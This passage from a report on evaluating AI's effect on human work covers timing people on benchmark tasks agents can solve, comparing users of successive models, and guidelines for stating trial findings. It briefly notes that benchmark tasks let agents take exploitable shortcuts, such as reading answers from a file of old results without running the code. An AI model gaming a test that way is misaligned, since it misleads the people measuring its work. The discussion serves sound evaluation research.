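A better model does not change such a test, but the mistakes in it may become outdated as newer models make different ones. Good scores on spotting them would then be weak evidence that people can catch the mistakes current models make.

#### Timing people on tasks the model can do

Tasks that agents can solve are still useful for measuring speed. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) revisited CORE-Bench, the benchmark on reproducing published research, after agents had nearly solved it. They also ran a small randomized study with 20 other papers from machine learning and the social sciences.

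Five of the researchers served as participants. Each had up to three hours per paper to reproduce one result from each of ten papers, five with an agent running GPT-5.4 and five without AI. Manual sessions lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with the agent, so the agent saved about 53% of the time. The true saving may be larger, because five of the 25 manual sessions reached the time limit and none of the sessions with the agent did.

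In 19 of the 25 sessions with the agent, the agent did all the work after a person started it. The study therefore mostly compares people to an agent, even though its subject is collaboration. That is fine for estimating time saved, but it shows little about what a skilled partner adds. In the other six sessions, people did anything from making a small suggestion to redirecting the agent completely, but six sessions are too few to study that contribution.

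Nadgir and colleagues had no independently verified results for the papers, so they could not measure whether faster work was also correct. They also point out that reproducing a paper by hand can teach a researcher about its code and data, which their study did not measure. The five participants were also authors, so they may have been biased toward the result they expected.

Their work on the benchmark shows why correctness must be checked separately. When they read records of agents attempting the original 45 tasks, they found errors in 15 tasks and exploitable shortcuts in 20. Some tasks, for example, let an agent read the answer from a file of old results without running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these problems. In the corrected version, the best agent still solved all 39 tasks.

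Two agents that each solved 97.4% of the corrected tasks also differed in price by roughly 60%. A researcher can therefore still use a set of solved tasks to help choose a tool for a study, even though the tasks no longer separate the tools by accuracy.

#### Comparing people who use successive models

A blog post, *Cyborg evals* (2026), proposes comparing people who use the current model with people who use the next one. Nobody would have to work without AI, so this avoids the main reason developers stayed out of METR's study. Some people may still object to using the older model if the new one is much better.

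The post's other argument is that software engineers have come to depend on AI, so their speed without it is no longer a stable baseline. In its hypothetical example, a task that took an engineer eight hours in 2024 would take 20 hours without AI today. If the task takes four hours with AI, the saving is 50% against the old baseline and 80% against the new one. The post has no measurements showing that engineers have become slower without AI, and developers' reluctance to work without it doesn't prove that they have. But if they have, a new study with a no-AI group would exaggerate what AI adds to the abilities people had before.

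Researchers can chain comparisons between models. If each of three new models cuts working time by 20% compared with the one before it, the total saving compared with the starting model is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. This assumes similar people and tasks at every step. Researchers also need different people or different tasks for each model, since someone who has already solved a task will be faster the second time.

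The post also proposes tracking the "cyborg gap", the difference between people with AI and AI alone. In chess, its historical example, computers were better than the best human players by 2005, but for a few years a person with a computer could still beat a computer alone. According to the post, that advantage had ended by 2017. If the same happens in programming, a comparison of people using two different models will increasingly be a comparison of the models, so researchers should also test both models alone.

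This proposal has no results yet, and none of the benchmarks the post suggests adapting had published scores for people working with AI. The post also recommends tasks that are hard for AI alone but easy for people with AI, which would bring back the selection problem for anyone measuring how much the new model helps with ordinary work.

### Stating what a finding covers

Choosing tasks the model fails is mainly a problem when a paper describes its finding more broadly than those tasks allow. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines and a template for stating a result. The template includes the people and task, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect and its uncertainty, the outcome, the comparison, the study period, and a reminder that anything beyond this scope needs more evidence.

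For a study of tasks that the model fails, a few more details are necessary: how the researchers chose the tasks, how many candidates they rejected, and how often the model alone solved the final set. The result of the consultants' brand case could then read:

Among 373 consultants at one firm, access to GPT-4 (April 2023 version) lowered the share of correct recommendations by 19 percentage points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval roughly 11 to 28). The study used one brand-strategy case, which the researchers designed so that GPT-4 would give a convincing wrong answer. The effect may differ on other tasks or with later models.

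The interval here is approximate, calculated from the group sizes. A full statement would also give GPT-4's own success rate on the case. Details about task selection belong in the abstract, because many readers will read nothing else.

The guidelines recommend requiring a *p*-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. The speedup in the paper-reproduction study meets this standard (*p* = 0.002), but the benefit of using Copilot in the CentaurEval study narrowly misses it (*p* = 0.007). The stricter standard also requires larger studies. In the earlier training-course example, with a model that solves 10% of the tasks, each group needs about 185 people instead of about 110. The guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them as a whole leads to better research.

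*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how far academic evaluations lag behind the newest models, cautions that a finding is not false just because it came from an old model. Someone has to repeat the work to find out whether the finding still holds.

Researchers can help later readers judge whether a finding still applies by stating it in terms of the model's success rate. For example, a paper could report that "training doubled people's success on tasks that the model alone solved less than 5% of the time." If a new model solves 60% of the same tasks, readers will know that the result no longer describes people using that model on those tasks. The result may still apply to harder tasks, but researchers would need a new study to establish that.
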